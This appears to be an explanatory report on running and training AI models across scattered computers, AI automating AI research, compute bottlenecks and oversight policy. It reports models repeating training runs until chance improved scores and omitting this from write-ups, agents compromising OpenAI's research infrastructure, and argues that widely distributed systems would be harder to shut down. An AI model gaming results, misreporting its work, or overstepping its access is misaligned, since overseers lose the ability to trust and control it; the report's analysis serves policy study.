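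Bandwidth becomes important again when a chain serves many users, because their lists travel together. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model among three GPUs and had it answer 32 requests at once, so every stage passed on 416 kilobytes per step. Communication took 18% of the time in a data center, but 57% when the GPUs were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the lists without changing any number and divides the requests into groups, so that one group's lists can travel while a GPU processes another's. On links slowed to 20 Mbit/s, it generated 67 tokens per second, which was 1.76 times as many as Petals but still only about 2 per request.

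Speculative decoding can speed up a single answer. A small model on the user's computer generates several possible continuations, and the large model checks them all in one trip through the chain. Suppose the small model sends 16 candidate tokens and the large one accepts three on average. For Chen and colleagues' model, sending the candidates over a 100 Mbit/s link with 50 milliseconds of latency takes about 67 milliseconds, while sending three tokens one after another takes 153. The limit of 2.5 tokens per second is therefore a limit on trips per second, and each trip can produce more than one token if the small model's predictions are accurate enough.

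With 32 users on a 20 Mbit/s link, the same method slows generation, because the candidates take 2.8 seconds to cross each link, whereas three ordinary steps take 0.7 seconds. BloomBee therefore turned speculative decoding off in all the tests that imitated Internet connections and used it only at data-center speeds.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

A split model can also learn. Petals lets users train a small set of extra parameters on their own computers while the servers' parameters stay fixed. The servers only pass gradients back through their layers, so several people can adapt the same model to different tasks without interfering. Adapting all of BLOOM's parameters instead would take almost 3 terabytes of GPU memory.

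Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers particularly well. Generating a model's attempts at problems is inference, and the attempts are independent of one another.

The model attempts each problem several times and learns only if some attempts score higher than others. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, all 16 fail in 85% of cases. The nodes would have to try nearly seven such problems, on average, to find one the model can learn from. Harder problems therefore make inference an even larger share of the work.

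In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, every node waits for the latest parameters before generating more attempts. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets nodes continue with older parameters, often 2 to 5 steps behind according to Epoch AI. In 2025, Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B. Strangers contributed the nodes that generated attempts, more than 800 by Epoch AI's count, while Prime Intellect updated the model's parameters on a cluster it trusted.

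Each step of the run worked as follows:

1. The cluster sent the current parameters, 62 gigabytes, to relay servers, from which the nodes downloaded them. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. The nodes made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming.
3. Other trusted computers, called validators, checked the attempts.
4. The cluster updated the parameters eight times, using 512 attempts each time.

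In the run with shorter answers, enough checked attempts were ready 22 minutes after the download, or 36 minutes after the cluster released the parameters. Each step took the cluster only 22 minutes, so the attempts were about two steps out of date when it used them. Using these older attempts let the cluster and the nodes work at the same time with little waiting. The nodes did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster.

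Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested how much delay the method could tolerate. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned as well from attempts that were up to four steps old as from fresh ones. A correct solution from an older version of the model is still a good example to learn from. But the test used a small model and short answers, and the team wants more research on delays beyond two steps.

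Few home computers could have taken part. At 92 Mbit/s, the average download speed reported by SpeedOf.Me, the parameters would take 90 minutes to arrive and would be four steps old by then. A node also needed at least three 24-gigabyte graphics cards to hold the model, because the validators rejected attempts from versions with fewer bits per parameter.

### Checking attempts from strangers

A node could save effort by generating attempts with a smaller model or by making them up. To prevent this, each node recorded a compact fingerprint of the numbers in the model's last layer every 32 tokens. A validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the results with the node's fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences between GPUs. Since the text already existed, the validator could process all its tokens in one pass, up to 100 times faster than the node had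 generated them. Recording the fingerprints slowed the nodes by only about 1%.

The validators also looked for other ways to cheat:

- **Stopping early.** An attempt had to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability of more than 10%.
- **Using two models.** A node might write the text with a small model and use the large one only for the fingerprints. The text would then contain too many tokens that the large model considers unlikely.
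- **Choosing easy problems.** A formula assigned the problems, based on the node's address, the step and the number of attempts it had already submitted.

The validators checked a random selection of the files, usually within a minute, and the system expelled nodes whose files failed. SETI@home had to repeat every piece of work to get similar assurance. But these checks would probably miss a node that generated two honest attempts at a problem and selected one to submit. The nodes also ran the programs that the model wrote for programming problems, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on the resulting scores, which is that they fall within the allowed range.

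INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than the model it started from, QwQ-32B. Its score on the mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, less than one problem out of 30, and its score for following instructions fell by two points. The team notes that QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is strong evidence that strangers' computers can supply usable attempts, but it shows little about how much a model can gain from them. Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

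### Teams of agents

Several complete models can also work together as agents, programs in which a model plans, uses tools and acts on the results. They exchange text, which needs very little bandwidth. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that teams of five agents used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens to review a piece of code. Even if all of that crossed the network, it would be less than 300 kilobytes and take about 0.06 seconds to upload from a home connection. A model the size of GPT-3, split across computers, sends that much over a single link to process 12 tokens. A latency of a tenth of a second also barely slows an agent that works for a minute between messages.

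Distance therefore hinders such a team only a little, but dividing the work can be a much bigger problem. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming tasks, some of which depended on others. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, but 0.88, a slowdown, when the agents divided the tasks among themselves. Agents that divided the tasks themselves overwrote one another's files and started tasks before finishing their prerequisites, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

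Amdahl's law also applied. When 90% of the work can run in parallel, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and most teams stayed well below the limit. On mostly serial tasks, teams with assigned work used nearly six times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 13% faster.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of the work instead of its speed. It compared one agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same computing budget.

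| Task | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Agents can study different sources in parallel in financial analysis, but each step in Minecraft depends on the last. The Minecraft teams used much of their budget on messages about tasks that needed only a few steps. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is rough, since the formula behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. If it holds, today's stronger models should gain less from teamwork on these tasks.

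### Talking or voting?

A team makes more attempts than a single agent, and this alone can improve its results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five independent answers 74.7%.

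Other experiments have had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent matched or beat five kinds of team when both used the same number of thinking tokens, unless something impaired the agent's use of the text it was given. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic only tied with a single agent, even when the team had two to three times as much computing.

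Agents that have all read the same text can't give each other new evidence about it. Discussion may still help them think, but so may more independent attempts. Teams have a clearer advantage when the material is too long for one agent to read. Anthropic found teams useful for this kind of research, but a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents. In its internal tests, a team did 90% better than a single agent on research tasks, according to ZenML. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from extra computation.

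Agents are also not yet good at combining what each knows. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measured how much worse pairs of agents performed when each had only part of the information, using 32 tasks and 11 models. The loss came mainly from the conversation rather than faulty reasoning, and changing the instructions for one stage of the conversation recovered part of the loss. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for multiple-choice questions among debating agents, the agents did worse than random guessing.

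Most of these comparisons give the team and the single agent the same amount of computing. But a single agent can't use most of a thousand idle computers. The success of voting is good news for their owner, because independent attempts require no messages until the end, when each computer sends only its answer. Voting works for questions with short answers, and a set of tests can pick out the best of many programs. Neither method speeds up a single line of reasoning. If a problem takes an agent a day of successive steps, a thousand nodes can make a thousand attempts in that day, but the first answer will still take about a day.

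## Would scattered computers help an AI improve itself today?

AI research includes both independent tasks and long chains of steps, and AI companies now give a growing share of this work to their own models.

### How much of the work AI already does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a broader measure, an index of the company's AI research and development. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not yet work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

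By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Even so, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

It is harder to tell how much faster research has become. When Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026, their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI speeds up the labor by a factor of about 1.55.

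Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a better training technique, and compared the results with a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for the extra time its method took, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. Newer models that probably knew the paper also failed to match its improvement, so the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. These are early results from a single task, and Owen and Bye point out that progress has been exceptionally fast.

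*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this to change soon and thinks a model could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though at first below the level of the leading models.

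### Which parts could run on scattered computers?

| Work | What a node sends and receives | How often | How well it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | instructions and code | every few minutes or hours | well, if the model fits on a node |
| Small experiments | a program, then its results | once per experiment | very well |
| Practice data | new parameters, then text | about every 20 minutes in INTELLECT-2 | well, on good connections |
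| Large training runs | gradients or changes to parameters | every few seconds, or about every 20 minutes with SparseLoCo | poorly |

**Writing code.** Agents that write code exchange little data, but the strongest models are too large for a home computer, so a volunteer's machine would have to run a weaker one. More agents might not help much anyway, because they would mostly add to the code waiting for review until review speeds up. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company had already found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

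**Small experiments.** AI Central's *Self-Improvement* describes ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that looks for better designs for one component of language models. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, an average of 11 hours each. If each experiment used one GPU, running them one after another would have taken 2.3 years. Running them all at once on 1,773 GPUs would have taken half a day, but no experiment could have built on another. Running them in 20 successive rounds on 89 GPUs would have let later experiments build on earlier ones and taken a little over nine days. A few seconds of network delay per round would have added only a minute or two.

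Experiments also benefit from agents that share what they learn. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing ideas and sharing their findings with each other. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's best, while two people closed 23% in about a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the main risk of relying on small experiments.

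**Practice data.** A model can write mathematics problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and learn from them, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. INTELLECT-2 showed that strangers' computers can do similar work. For the SYNTHETIC-2 project, Prime Intellect split the model into a pipeline, so a node could help generate data without holding all the parameters. Demand for such data will probably grow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a forecast that Internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. They add that fields such as biology may depend on slow real-world tests, which more computers can't replace.

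**Large training runs** are the hardest work to spread across scattered computers, but they use a small part of the budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models took 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Some of that work also needs a large cluster, so the share that could move to scattered computers is smaller than 77–90%, but nobody has published a figure.

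Final runs also limit the pace of improvement. They can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every better model needed a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however many computers ran experiments. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

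### Does progress depend on computing power or ideas?

Extra computers help most if experiments are what limits AI research. If better ideas are enough, an AI could improve itself on the hardware it already has. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the question with a formula for the quality of algorithms, A:

growth of A = constant × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

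Here K is the computing power available for research, L is the number of researchers (human or AI), and F is the effective effort the two produce together. The exponent φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, L grows with A, because better algorithms let the same hardware run more AI researchers.

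The outcome depends on how well researchers can substitute for computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, K limits F no matter how many researchers there are. Growth then accelerates without limit only if φ is above 1, in which case human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which earlier researchers considered possible.

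Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But the largest models were growing, so experiments at close to full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

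Both estimates use the same 27 data points and assume that the ratio of research computing to training computing stayed constant for ten years, so neither is strong evidence.

Chan and colleagues think that AI research could accelerate dramatically through software alone. They cite estimates that, after full automation, the growing number of AI researchers would more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. On those estimates, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else held it back, but the need for experiments might. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the sceptics' argument that even after researchers get as much as possible out of each experiment, they need more experiments over time because the easy ideas run out first.

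Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that some innovations depend on scale, so fast software progress may require ever larger training runs. It calls this argument suggestive and the evidence for it shaky. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also criticize the data on both sides of the debate.

The progress of companies with few chips is some evidence that ideas suffice. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a company that is behind can learn from the leaders which ideas work, and an AI at the frontier can't. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* also reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors a lack of chips was holding China back.

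How much scattered computers would help depends as much on the size of useful experiments as on how many are needed. If a leading training run uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a node with eight H100s, running at the speed assumed earlier for Microsoft's site near Atlanta, would take six days to run an experiment a millionth that size and more than 16 years to run one a thousandth that size. Scattered nodes would therefore help most if AI research needs a great many experiments and very small ones are informative. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, each one is a large training run.

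### What a scattered network could add

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and no single site has more than a small part of it. Five leading laboratories together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 39% of the stock at the time, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

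Volunteers own few of the other chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total. Even if every chip the laboratories used came from these five companies, the companies would still own about half of the rest. Using most scattered hardware therefore means renting it from a few large firms.

Home computers also have too little memory for a leading model, and training across many of them takes more computation to reach the same result.

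Unreliable owners are less of a problem for experiments than for training. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ideas are real improvements, and that 5% of the others look like improvements because of chance, faulty hardware or cheating. About 60 ideas will then look like improvements, but about 50 of them won't be. Repeating those 60 experiments on trusted computers adds only 6% to the work, whereas SETI@home had to duplicate everything. Repeating them won't recover good ideas that faulty computers reported as failures, but research can still progress if some ideas are missed, just as RSA-129 was factored despite missed relations.

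Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for companies. A laboratory that used strangers' computers would have to send them its unreleased ideas, and often its model. Sarma and colleagues already consider the agents inside laboratories a security problem, because anyone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the development of later systems.

A leading company would also gain very little, because a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would add less than 1% to the computing power of one leading site. People without a data center stand to gain more, because they could use borrowed machines to test many small changes to an open model.

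### The arguments of 2001

Rogers assumed that any AI must have strongly interdependent data. Ordinary training fits this description, but DiLoCo needs far fewer exchanges between nodes, and a finished model that fits on one node needs none. Rogers was wrong to expect that any work an AI could distribute would have almost no effect on its core. An experiment that runs for 11 hours and returns a few numbers can change how a company builds its next model.

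Rogers was right that a better-connected rival would win. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. In an average round, 24 nodes submitted updates to Covenant-72B, and if each had eight B200s, they were equivalent to roughly 500 H100s. But Rogers had imagined the rival in a basement, and a basement cluster today would be as far behind OpenAI as the volunteers' computers are.

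Yudkowsky's claim that software can adapt to slow links has held up well, as SparseLoCo shows. But people redesigned the software in that case, and Owen and Bye's test suggests that AI was not yet good at inventing training methods in 2026. Yudkowsky's picture of a mind with a huge number of small, fast thoughts also resembles how laboratories now use agents, except that the agents work in data centers.

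His view that software was the main constraint looks weaker. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the average speed of SETI@home in 2001 and 2002, that would have taken 23,000 years, and even a thousand such networks would have needed 23 years, not counting communication time. A better algorithm might need far less computation, so this doesn't prove him wrong about what was possible. But the AI that people actually built wasn't possible until hardware improved. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold.

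Finney worried that an AI might need the Internet to become superhuman, but need superhuman skill to move there. That problem has mostly disappeared, because people developed the methods for slow links and companies bought enough chips to make the move unnecessary. The "idiot savant" AI he suggested as a way out now partly exists. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

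### What follows for oversight

Rules that depend on finding large data centers become weaker if training spreads. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that a government still knows whom to hold responsible when one company trains a model at several sites, but there may be no such company when many owners train a model over the Internet. Some laws also apply only to models whose training exceeds a certain number of FLOP, and these are harder to enforce if no single provider of computers sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues want providers to verify their customers' identities and monitor large workloads, and they judged that work on such measures was too slow.

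A system that runs in many places is also harder to switch off. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that training depended on and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers. In a network with hundreds of owners and no central control, someone would have to persuade or compel each owner to shut the system down.

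No training network had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Covenant-72B still relied on a validator, Pluralis-8B on a central service that admitted nodes, and INTELLECT-2 on a trusted cluster. Switching off any of these would have stopped that network's training. People would have kept any copies of the model they had already downloaded, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized hardware, most of it in data centers that governments can find.

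In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate AI through computing power, call the fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a leading model, even across many sites, so a government can track their purchases. Building and connecting the sites is also hard to hide. The article adds that reinforcement learning could change this because it needs less communication. Kryś and colleagues agree that computing power will remain important. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, since those companies can quickly adopt any useful method the volunteers invent.

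Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for the largest models, which Internet projects are still far from being able to train, but it is less reassuring about smaller ones. Epoch AI points out that Internet projects limit which models can be regulated through large data centers. Training also becomes more efficient over time, so a network of a given size can produce a more capable model each year.

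For now, the fastest automation of AI research is happening inside the large data centers, and governments know little about it. Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They propose standard reports on how much of the research AI does and what limits its pace. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute warns that progress could happen faster than safeguards can be tested. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination.

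Such pacing would be difficult even without scattered computers. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. An agreement to slow AI research would therefore have to cover experiments as well as large training runs, and small experiments are the easiest part of the work to spread across scattered computers.
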